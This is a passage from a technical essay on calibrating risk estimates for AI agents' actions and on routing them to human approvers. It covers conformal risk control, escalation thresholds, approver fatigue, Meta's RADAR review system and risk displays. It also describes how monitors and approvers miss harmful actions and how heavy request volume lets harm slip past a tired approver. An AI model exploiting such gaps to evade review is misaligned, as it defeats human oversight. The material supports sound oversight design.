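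The actions also have to be independent, and those within one run are not. If an agent has misunderstood the task, many of its steps may be harmful. In the worst case, 3,000 actions from 60 runs provide no more information than 60 independent observations, so the limit is about 5%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping only one action from each run when they set a threshold.

Even then, with 40,000 simulated records, their method could not certify an average loss (harm weighted by severity) below about 1.4%, although the true figure was under 0.5%. Their formula works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it leaves a wide margin when losses are rare. A formula designed for rare events would do better, but any formula would still need thousands of outcomes. A team can make better use of its labelling time by checking a larger share of high-scoring actions, where most harm should be, as long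 as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When an approver vetoes an action, nobody can learn whether it would have caused harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes enter the data.

For example, a scorer gives a 5% risk of harm to each of 1,000 actions, 50 of which would do harm. The approver notices warning signs that the scorer missed and vetoes 400 actions, including 44 of the harmful ones. Of the 600 that run, 6 do harm, so the log shows a harm rate of 1%. The scorer's estimate was right, but it now looks five times too high. If the developers recalibrate the scorer on this log, it will show 1% for the next 1,000 such actions, and an approver who trusts that figure may let through actions that the previous approver would have caught. Counting every veto as a harmful action would also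 mislead, because it would put the rate at 41%.

Lin and colleagues recommend that when an estimate controls whether an agent stops, evaluators turn that control off during testing or correct for the selection it causes. Turning it off is reasonable in an isolated test environment but not on a live payment system. On a live system, a team can have specialists judge a random sample of the stopped actions, or run some of them on a copy of the data, as Caper does with commands. It could also allow a few randomly chosen low-severity actions despite their high estimates, and give their outcomes extra weight to represent similar actions that it stopped. The team would still learn little about actions too severe to run even as a test, so it has to base those estimates on judgement.

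### When the agent changes

A scorer's calibration depends on the actions it sees. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compute upper limits on the Brier score of models that judge whether a chatbot's responses are safe. These limits hold only while the chatbot, its standing instructions, its way of generating text and the mix of prompts stay the same. Any change that affects what the judge sees requires computing new limits.

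Few agents stay the same for long. The vendor replaces the model, a tool gains a new option, or users start to trust the agent with larger jobs. If only the mix of actions changes, reweighting old data can help. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for an agent that operates phone apps. If a banking app made up 5% of the calibration data and now makes up 15% of use, each banking example counts three times. But reweighting doesn't help if an update to the app changes what a button does, because the old examples are then wrong.

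A different approach adjusts the gate as outcomes arrive. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a number λ that sets how cautious the system is, and update it after each action:

λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>t</sub> − α)

Here ℓ is the observed loss, α the target rate and η the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1%, one harmful action raises caution as much as 999 harmless ones lower it. The long-run loss stays within the target even if conditions change in hostile ways, provided that enough caution eventually prevents harm. The method requires no data on what vetoed actions would have done, but someone has to notice every harm, because an undiscovered leak counts as a harmless action and makes the system less cautious. The method also adjusts to a new danger only after the damage is done, so it is poorly suited to irreversible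 actions.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control sets a threshold that limits harm even if the scores themselves are badly calibrated. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to complete runs of agents that look up documents and use tools. They combine the risk scores of a run's steps into one score,

S = 1 − Π<sub>j</sub> (1 − S<sub>j</sub>)

which is the calculation that turned a hundred risks of 0.5% into 39%. The system accepts a run if *S* is at or below a threshold λ. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by asking a person.

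To choose λ, they take *n* past runs and check which ones failed. For a given threshold, the loss *R*<sub>i</sub>(λ) is 1 if the system would have accepted run *i* and the run failed, and 0 otherwise. They then pick the largest λ for which

(1 + Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub>(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 past runs and a target α of 1%, the threshold can rise as long as no more than nine failed runs fall below it, since (1 + 9)/1,000 is 1%. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the possibility that the next run fails. It also means that a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 past runs, and with exactly 999, no failed run may fall below the threshold.

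The guarantee is that the probability of the next run being both accepted and a failure is at most α. It requires that past and future runs be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that a higher threshold never reduce the loss. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

The guarantee limits accepted runs that fail as a share of all runs, including those the system stops. If α is 1% and the system accepts only 20% of runs, up to 5% of the accepted ones could fail. Feng and colleagues, who use the same rule for single taps and text entries, write that a 1% setting keeps harm to 1% of "autonomous actions", but their formula bounds harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed ones. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Because the guarantee only holds on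 average, 999 runs can be enough here, while a 95% confidence limit of 0.1% takes 3,000.

A system can meet any failure target by stopping everything, so the share of runs it stops matters as much as the failure rate. In one of Opoku and Banahene's simulations, the target for accepted failures was 8%, and tools and document searches became less reliable partway through. Judging only the final answer let the rate of accepted failures rise to 10.4%. Their full method kept it at 0.6% but intervened in 68% of runs. A version that scored whole runs without adjusting for the change did nearly as well, with a 1.3% rate of accepted failures and interventions in 64% of runs, so most of the benefit came from looking at the earlier steps.

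Once conditions change, the exact guarantee no longer applies. Opoku and Banahene replace it with a looser one that adds a margin for how much current runs differ from earlier ones. In their audit of a similar test, the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, although the measured rate of accepted failures was 0.3%. A limit that loose is useful mainly as a sign that the calibration data are out of date. Even when the exact guarantee holds, it gives a threshold for a whole stream of runs and doesn't provide a probability to show beside each request.

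### Errors that an average hides

Calibration is measured across all actions that share an estimate, so an estimate can be calibrated overall but wrong for a particular type of action. Suppose a scorer gives 2% to 900 file edits and 100 payments, and 9 of the edits and 11 of the payments are harmful. The 2% is perfectly calibrated because 20 of the 1,000 actions are harmful, but the true rate is 1% for edits and 11% for payments. An approver who sees "2%" beside a payment gets a figure that is more than five times too low, possibly for the type of action where mistakes do the most harm.

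Real models show similar patterns. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search and other evidence-gathering tools tend to make agents overconfident, so calibration depends on the tools an agent uses. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of content moderators, the model with the lowest overall ECE also missed the most harmful items.

Calibration also changes over the course of a run. Lin and colleagues had a model estimate its chance of success at each step while it looked up answers to questions. Its estimates were 17 percentage points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Isotonic regression on all the steps together reduced the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the model's estimates for late steps remained almost as overconfident as before.

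The obvious remedy is to check each type of action separately, but that makes the shortage of harmful examples worse. If a hundred payments cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between the average estimate and the observed rate in each group, which needs far fewer cases than a binned ECE and shows the direction of the error. For recalibration, a team could fit Platt scaling with one shared slope *a* and a separate *b* for each type of action. Edits and payments would then both help to fit the slope, while payments could still get a higher baseline risk.

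## Choosing which actions reach a person

Once a scorer produces usable probabilities, someone has to choose the threshold at which the software asks a person to review an action. The choice depends on how much time and effort a review takes, how bad the harm would be, and how often the approver would notice a problem.

### A threshold from costs

As before, *p* is the probability of harm and *H* the loss if it happens. Let *c* be the cost of a review (mostly the approver's time) and *r* the share of harmful actions that the approver catches. If the action runs without review, the average loss is *pH*. If the software asks, someone pays *c*, and the harm still happens when the approver misses it, so the average loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

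p > c / (rH)

If a review costs $1 and the harm would cost $10,000, a perfect approver should review any action with more than a 0.01% chance of causing that harm. In an experiment by Anthropic, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and that catch rate raises the threshold to about 0.07%. A less reliable approver should get fewer requests because each review prevents less harm.

These thresholds are usually well below the approver's break-even point, because reviewing a request is a smaller loss than vetoing a harmless action. Many requests will therefore arrive with a risk estimate that, taken alone, favours approving them. Asking the approver helps only if they have or find information that wasn't used in the estimate.

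Because severity varies between actions, the rule is more useful written as *pH* > *c*/*r*. A perfect approver should see any action with an expected loss above $1, while one who catches 13.6% should see only those above about $7.35. For the weaker approver, an action that could do $50 of damage is worth a request only if its risk is above about 15%, and an action that could do at most $5 of damage is never worth a request.

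*Act or Escalate?* derives the same threshold for a perfect reviewer and proves that estimates that are consistently too high or too low raise the average cost. It also tests whether language models apply such a threshold. The models predicted outcomes such as whether a loan application would succeed, often with a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, and then chose between acting and asking a person. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly asking to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%.

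Telling the models the penalties for errors and for asking didn't reliably fix this. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, the models should have asked whenever their accuracy was below 75%. Stating the penalties raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices from 62% to only 64%, or to 79% if it also reasoned at length. Fine-tuning raised it to nearly 100%, but the model learned to read the accuracy from the hint and do a short calculation, which ordinary software can do if it has the estimate.

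### What the rule leaves out

Approvers sometimes veto harmless actions. If they do this to a share *w* of harmless actions, at a cost of *V* each time, the threshold becomes

p > (c + wV) / (rH + wV)

Suppose the approver who catches 13.6% also vetoes 5% of harmless actions, and each needless veto costs $20. This adds about $1 to the average cost of a request and raises the threshold from 0.07% to 0.15%.

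In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a related rule for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one. The small model should hand over the task when its chance of success is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the larger model's chance of success, γ is the penalty for handing over and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. Even if γ is zero, the small model should hand over only when the larger one is more likely to succeed. Shaikh also proves an upper bound on the extra loss from using imperfect estimates, and this bound shrinks as the estimates become better calibrated.

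The simple rule also leaves out the option of blocking an action without asking anyone. If blocking a harmless action costs the same $20, the software should ask the approver from the last example only when the risk is between about 0.15% and 0.21%. Below that range it should let the action run. Above it, the software should block the action, because the approver misses so many harmful actions that blocking is cheaper than asking. For an approver who makes no mistakes, the range is 0.01% to 95%. These figures depend on the assumed costs, but they show that few actions may be worth asking a weak approver about.

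A person's *r* is not fixed either. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were being tested on spotting them. If people catch a larger share of harmful requests when such requests are common, a stricter filter could raise *r* by removing harmless ones. The two groups differed in too many ways for this comparison to establish that effect.

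Whether an agent should ask a person also depends on what other questions are waiting. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits. It can also keep looking for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no rule that considers each agent separately is always optimal, since answering one question delays the others.

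Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost averaged within 0.07% of the optimum and was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model covers questions about missing information and assumes every answer is correct. At an approval gate, any such method would also have to account for harmful actions the person approves.

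### Why most flagged actions can be harmless

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, and compare two filters:

| | Sensitive filter | Selective filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions flagged | 93.4% | 83% |
| Share of harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 | 40 |
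| Total flagged | 858 | 48 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.1% | 17% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. The sensitive filter finds about one more harmful action than the selective one but generates 810 more requests.

By the simple rule, the 810 extra requests are worth making, because they cost $810 at $1 each and an approver who catches 13.6% would prevent about $1,400 of additional harm. But this assumes that an approver would read each of 858 requests as carefully as each of 48. If the shorter queue raised the catch rate to 15.3%, the selective filter would prevent as much harm with about one-eighteenth of the requests.

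The detection and false-alarm rates are Anthropic's published figures for the first stage of Claude Code's classifier and for both stages together. The base rate of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the miss rate on a separate set of 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Claude Code usually returns blocked actions to the agent instead of asking a person, so the 858 requests are hypothetical.

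The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, it would fall to about 2% for the selective filter and 0.1% for the sensitive one. The number of false alarms would barely change, because it depends almost entirely on how many harmless actions the agent proposes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. It also cites a 2025 result in which having people review selected cases instead of everything improved detection by about 15% at the same false-alarm rate. It attributes the improvement to people's limited attention, since reviewing everything leaves less for each case.

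A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many requests for human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review for 39.2% of cases and the second for 29.6%, plausibly because the second was better at identifying which of its answers were likely to be wrong. So a team choosing a scorer should compare how much harm each candidate finds at the number of requests its approvers can handle.

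### An approver who tires

Turan simulated an approver whose reliability falls as requests accumulate. The chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where *C* is the approver's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the approver catches everything in the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further one until reliability reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th.

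Turan ran the 125 coding-agent actions from the earlier scoring test through this model with different thresholds. Dangerous actions could get through because the scorer let them run or because the tired approver missed them.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
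| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, more human review can make a system less safe. At a capacity of 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked a person about 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it asked about every action.

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption. Turan chose its perfect start, rate of decline and floor without fitting them to data from real approvers. The model also has no breaks or recovery. The order of the actions probably matters too. If the dangerous ones had been spread evenly through the list, only about 51% of them would get through under the formula when every action is escalated, not 57%.

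The result also depends on the scorer. Dangerous actions that run without review are never caught, whereas even the most tired approver in the model catches 20% of those reviewed. Removing requests at random would therefore let more dangerous actions through. A filter helps only if it removes mostly harmless requests, which moves the dangerous ones earlier in the queue, when the approver is more alert. Turan's scorer did this well enough to help, although about two-thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous. At a real gate, where most requests are harmless, a filter could remove far more.

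Turan's curve can also be used to estimate the cost that the simple rule leaves out. If an approver with a capacity of 25 has a long queue and the software adds one harmless request at the front, every later request moves back one place, which lowers the sum of their chances of being caught by 0.8. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the extra request adds $8 of expected harm to the $1 cost of reading it. The threshold for a fresh approver then rises from 0.01% to 0.09%. An attacker can also exploit heavy request volume, because a harmful action is easier to get past an approver who has already handled many harmless ones.

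### Learning when to defer

Turan's simulation draws on research into when a machine should leave a decision to a person. Early work, starting with C. K. Chow in 1970, let a classifier decline to answer when it was too uncertain. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how good the person is at the task. They proposed learning to defer, which trains a system to account for human mistakes as well as its own. Accounting for human mistakes in the escalation rule means estimating *r* instead of assuming it is 1.

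Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, account for unequal error costs and limits on each person's workload. Their system, DeCCaF, uses a classifier to estimate whether a bank-account application is fraudulent and a second model to predict how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. An optimiser then divides a batch of cases among the analysts and the classifier without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

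If an approver can handle 50 requests a day and 80 would pass the cost rule, the software has to pick the 50 where review prevents the most expected harm, *prH*. The threshold then depends on the day's workload. The 50 it picks aren't always the riskiest, because an action with a high *p* may be so subtle that this approver would almost certainly miss the problem.

DeCCaF treats a person's error rate as constant through the day. FALCON, the system Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) present in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead tracks how many cases the person has already handled. The simulated people improve as they warm up, then get worse along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error when to ask a person, while keeping the share of cases that go to people within a set range.

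On four sets of images, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different divisions of work between people and AI, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The people in these tests were also simulated, and when they barely tired, dividing the work had no clear benefit over leaving it all to the people or all to the AI. One test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists reading mammograms. At the start, the radiologists caught 78% of the cases they should have caught, and after 100 readings they caught 66%. Turan's approver, by contrast, falls from 100% to 20% within 65 requests. With the radiologists' curve, the extra request in the earlier example would add $1.20 of expected harm instead of $8. There is still a case for filtering, but how strict the filter should be depends heavily on the fatigue curve, which researchers have not yet measured for people approving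 agents' actions.

### Routing code changes at Meta

A threshold of 0.01% is hard to use because a team would need about 30,000 harmless outcomes to support an estimate that low, as the previous section showed. Ranking actions by risk and choosing what share to send to people takes much less data. Meta does this for changes to its code, many of which AI agents now write. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR.

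RADAR first checks each change against fixed conditions. For example, it doesn't approve changes to open-source code or to code covered by financial-reporting rules. A trained model then scores how likely the change is to cause a serious fault in a live product and ranks it against other changes. For AI-written changes, the score usually has to be in the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the change comes from a set of instructions with a good record. For changes written by people, the default is the safest 5%. Finally, a language model reads the code, and the change passes only if the model finds no sign of risk and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. AI-written changes that pass still wait for a set time, during which a person can reject them.

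The ranking can be useful without accurate probabilities. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whatever the base rate. A percentile cutoff also keeps the number of requests predictable, but it doesn't limit the risk. If a new agent made every change twice as dangerous and Meta recomputed the percentiles, the same share would still pass.

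RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. These changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them at one-third the rate. The comparison doesn't show that automated review is safer than human review of the same changes, because RADAR picks easy, low-risk changes that would probably cause fewer problems however they were reviewed.

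Meta also relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety outcomes stayed stable and that 60% of eligible changes now pass. But they combine reversals and incidents from before and after Meta relaxed the threshold, and they acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time, so we can't tell from these figures how much risk the looser threshold added.

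Adams and colleagues contrast this use of risk scores with earlier work that showed scores to reviewers. RADAR uses its score to remove low-risk changes from the queue, and its results don't show whether the people reviewing the remaining changes would decide better if they saw the score.

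## Numbers, words, colours and graded warnings

Once an action reaches the approver, the software still has to put the estimate on a screen. The same 2% could appear in at least five ways:

| Display | What it tells the approver | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "2%" | The estimate itself | What the 2% is a share of |
| "1 in 50" | The same, as a count of similar actions | Which actions count as similar |
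| "Medium" | A position on a scale that someone chose | Where the scale's boundaries lie, and often whether it measures probability or severity |
| An amber mark | That this request needs more attention than a green one | The same as "medium" |
| "20 times the usual rate for this agent" | That the action is unusual | The usual rate |

### Percentages, frequencies and multiples

An approver can compare "2%" directly with a break-even point, but may still misunderstand it. In 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues published a survey that asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. It means rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, but many thought it meant rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. An approver might similarly take "2% risk" to mean that 2% of the files are in danger. The wording "Of 50 deletions like this one, about 1 destroys work that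 exists nowhere else" is longer but harder to misread.

Gigerenzer is also known for research on natural frequencies, which are counts that include the base rate. The selective filter from the previous section flags 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, when 0.1% of all actions are harmful. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely a flagged action is to be harmful. It is easier with counts. Of 10,000 actions, 10 are harmful, and the filter flags 8 of those and 40 harmless ones, so 8 of the 48 flagged actions are harmful. In experiments that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1995, students solved 16% of such problems when they got percentages and 46% when they got natural frequencies.

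Natural frequencies help because they simplify a calculation. A calibrated scorer has already done that calculation, so this benefit doesn't show that "1 in 50" works better than "2%". Natural frequencies would be more useful for teaching approvers why most of the requests they see are harmless. The "1 in 50" format also makes requests harder to compare, because the second number gets bigger as the risk gets smaller, as in "1 in 200". Stating every estimate out of 1,000 avoids this.

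Multiples such as "20 times the usual rate" are the riskiest numerical format. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are usually harmful, 20 times that is 2%, above the 1% break-even point from the branch-deletion example. If the usual rate is 0.001%, 20 times that is only 0.02%, and the approver should click Yes. In 1995, British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had gone from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer and colleagues later cited an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions the following year. A multiple can still help an approver notice that an agent is behaving unusually, as long as the actual probability is shown next to it.

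### What people take words to mean

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people interpret probability words, and some of the best-known experiments use climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives each probability phrase in its reports a fixed meaning. "Very likely" means above 90%, "unlikely" below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people to read sentences from a report and estimate the probability each phrase meant. Their estimates differed significantly from the official values, even when the readers had the official definitions.

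A larger study in 2014 used samples from 24 countries. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016). Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Another group saw the numerical range beside each phrase, and for the most extreme phrases this doubled the share of readings that matched the official meaning. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with the ranges, only 40% of people gave matching percentages. Budescu attributed this to the influence of people's own views of the climate.

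These studies measured comprehension, not decisions, but they suggest that an approver could read "very unlikely" as well above the scorer's 2%. Even an approver who knows the official definition can't tell from "very unlikely" whether the risk is 0.3% or 4%, and in the branch example those risks require opposite decisions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that negative terms such as "unlikely" can also make readers doubt the evidence behind a statement and the agreement among experts. An approver might take "unlikely to cause harm" to mean that the scorer had found little evidence of risk, when it had estimated the risk at 4%.

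Using a language model to write the phrase adds another source of error. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated probabilities, centred on values from 5% to 95%, and had them choose the best of seven phrases, from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely". They then compared the choices with published numerical ranges for each phrase. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, and those of the other models by 24 to 41 points, mostly because they overstated the probability. With an error that large, a model could describe an unlikely risk as "about as likely as not". Stating the central probability in the prompt didn't help, so the models' difficulty was in choosing the words.

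Most of these models were small, and newer ones probably do better. But GPT-5.4's good result means that it used the phrases roughly as experts define them, and Budescu's readers did not interpret them that way. A model can choose the officially correct phrase and still mislead the approver. The study also included no probabilities below 5%, where most decisions at a gate would fall. If a gate needs words at all, a fixed table that converts numbers into phrases costs less to run than a model and always gives the same answer, and the number can appear next to the phrase.

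### Colours and risk matrices

People can notice a colour without reading, but they take longer to work out what level it stands for than they do with a number. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) timed how quickly 29 people identified a confidence level of 25%, 50% or 75% shown in various formats. They took 1.1 seconds on average with a plain number and 1.5 seconds with a colour without a number.

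The colour often comes from a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a label such as "medium". In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the medium bands run from 1% to 10% for probability and from $1,000 to $100,000 for severity. An action with a 0.9% chance of losing $90,000 has low probability and medium severity, and falls in a green cell. An action with a 1.1% chance of losing $1,100 is medium on both and falls in an amber cell. The expected loss is $810 for the green action and about $12 for the amber one.

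Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When more likely harms tend to be smaller, a matrix can be worse than ranking at random. Agents' actions plausibly follow that pattern, since overwriting a scratch file is common and wiping customer records is rare. Software that has a probability and a loss for each action can multiply them instead of using a matrix, choose the colour from the result and show both numbers beside it.

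### Alarms with more than two levels

An ordinary alarm has one threshold and is either on or off. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has at least two thresholds, so it can show amber when a problem is possible and red when it is probable. Graded alarms are the closest thing in human factors research to showing approvers a risk estimate.

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz introduced the idea of graded warnings in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while monitoring a display of numbers for signs of a problem, aided by either an ordinary alarm or one with four levels. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, the graded alarm improved monitoring when the tracking was difficult and made no difference to the tracking itself. The experiment had only four participants,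 so it could show little more than that the idea was worth testing.

Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey ran a better test in 2014. Sixty people played the operator of a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies, which required some arithmetic, and every eight seconds they also had to decide whether to repair a container that might be faulty. Half had an ordinary alarm. The other half had a graded alarm that flagged the same number of containers but split the alerts into 52 warnings and 16 alarms per 100 containers. Of the 16 alarms, 14 were correct. Half of each group could also click a button to inspect the container before deciding.

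| Response | Ordinary alarm | Graded: warning | Graded: alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, with no inspection button | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Inspected first, with the button | 92% | 92% | 37% |

Without the button, people with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions. With the button, both groups made equally few errors, but the graded-alarm group got more orders right, probably because they spent less time inspecting. Approvers can usually investigate a request, so the second result is more relevant to them and suggests that a graded mark would mainly save them time. However, inspecting a container took one click and settled the question, whereas finding out whether anyone needs `export-v2` may mean waiting for a colleague to reply.

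A later experiment in the same laboratory was less favourable. It gave each of 60 students one of four alarms and no way to inspect anything. The three-level alarm was not significantly better than an ordinary alarm with a low threshold. The four-level alarm was significantly better, but an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold performed best. Its users also missed the fewest faults, although the alarm itself missed more than the others. About 69% of its alerts were correct, so people acted on nearly all of them. Most users of the four-level alarm ignored the lowest level, and half responded to nearly every alert at the level below the top, so it worked almost like a yes-or-no alarm. If approvers treat coloured marks the same way, a team might gain more by raising the threshold for asking them than by grading the requests they get.

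Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit either. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. Overall, they did not spot conflicts faster or more accurately with three alert levels than with two. In the first experiment, their tracking was about 7% worse with three levels. In the second, they spotted conflicts less accurately with three levels when the tracking was hard. The middle level covered only near misses and narrow conflicts, which were the hardest cases to judge, so the pilots may have learned little from it that they could use.

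In these last three studies, at least 30% of the cases were real problems. At a gate where 17% or 1% of flagged actions are harmful, even the top warning level might consist mostly of false alarms, and people might ignore it too.

### A separate figure for each case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied an aid that helps pilots detect and respond to ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

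This is good evidence that a figure for the current case can be more useful than an average. But the figure described the aid's confidence in itself, not the probability of harm. Part of the benefit may also have come from users changing course as the figure changed, which an approver usually can't do after clicking Yes to a deletion.

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, by Spain and Bliss, reports an experiment with calibrated confidence figures. Forty-one students saw radar images for one second each and judged whether they contained a target. A detection aid then showed a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75% as a number, a bar and a colour, and a target was present in that share of the images. With clear images, the students reported a target in 34%, 52% and 77% of cases respectively, so they followed the figures closely.

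They also made more false alarms as the figure rose. When the image was clear and contained no target, they reported one 63% of the time at 75% confidence, compared with 36% when the aid gave no advice. Spain and Bliss describe this as a form of automation bias, but it is partly sensible, since someone who is unsure should say "target" more often when targets are more common. The reverse effect is more worrying for an approver, because a low estimate makes it easier to approve a harmful action. Matching the veto rate to the estimate isn't enough either, since vetoing 2% of the requests marked "2%" prevents little harm unless the approver picks the harmful ones.

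The aid's reputation also affected students' answers. With blurred images and 75% confidence, they reported a target in 20.3 of 24 cases when the aid was supposedly advanced and in 17.8 when it was supposedly obsolete, although the figures were equally accurate. An impressive name for the scorer could therefore change how approvers interpret its estimates.

Price's second experiment found no effect of the display. One hundred people chose prescription drug plans from tables of 15, with software that suggested a plan. Four groups saw the software's confidence as a number, a pie chart, a verbal category or a face, and a fifth group saw no confidence information. The four formats did not differ in how much people trusted the software, how often they followed it or how accurately they chose. The fifth group also followed the suggestions more when they were more reliable. Participants could study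 the plans and look at alternative answers, so the confidence displays may have added little to what they could find out for themselves. An estimate should help an approver most when it draws on facts that the request doesn't show.

### What to show beside the figure

Severity and reversibility need their own line because the break-even point depends on them, as the branch example showed. That argument is arithmetic, and we can't infer from it how approvers would weigh the two pieces of information under time pressure.

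The reason for an estimate gives the approver something to check. The reason should describe the situation without advising the approver to approve or veto. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with an icing aid that described the problem, an aid that told them what to do, or no aid. Both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots who used them did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if the aid gave instructions.

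Evidence on longer explanations is mixed. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six kinds of support for people planning meals for diabetics, with 18 people per condition. Accuracy improved when people saw the AI's confidence, but not significantly when the AI asked them questions to make them reflect. The abstract and results section contradict each other on whether written explanations improved accuracy, and people who got them rated the system as more complex afterwards. Everyone answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, then with the extra support, so some of the improvement may come from having another try.

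If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is 4%, and an approver who has to decide immediately should treat it like a firm 4%. Investigating is more likely to be useful than with a firm 4%, because it could show that the risk is really 1% or 7%. Words convey this uncertainty poorly, at least when a model chooses them. In the study by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, even GPT-5.4 mostly picked moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however uncertain the prediction was. Giving the number of past cases is more concrete. If 48 of 1,200 similar deletions caused harm, the estimate is 4% and the true rate is probably between 3% and 5%.

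### A request to delete three branches

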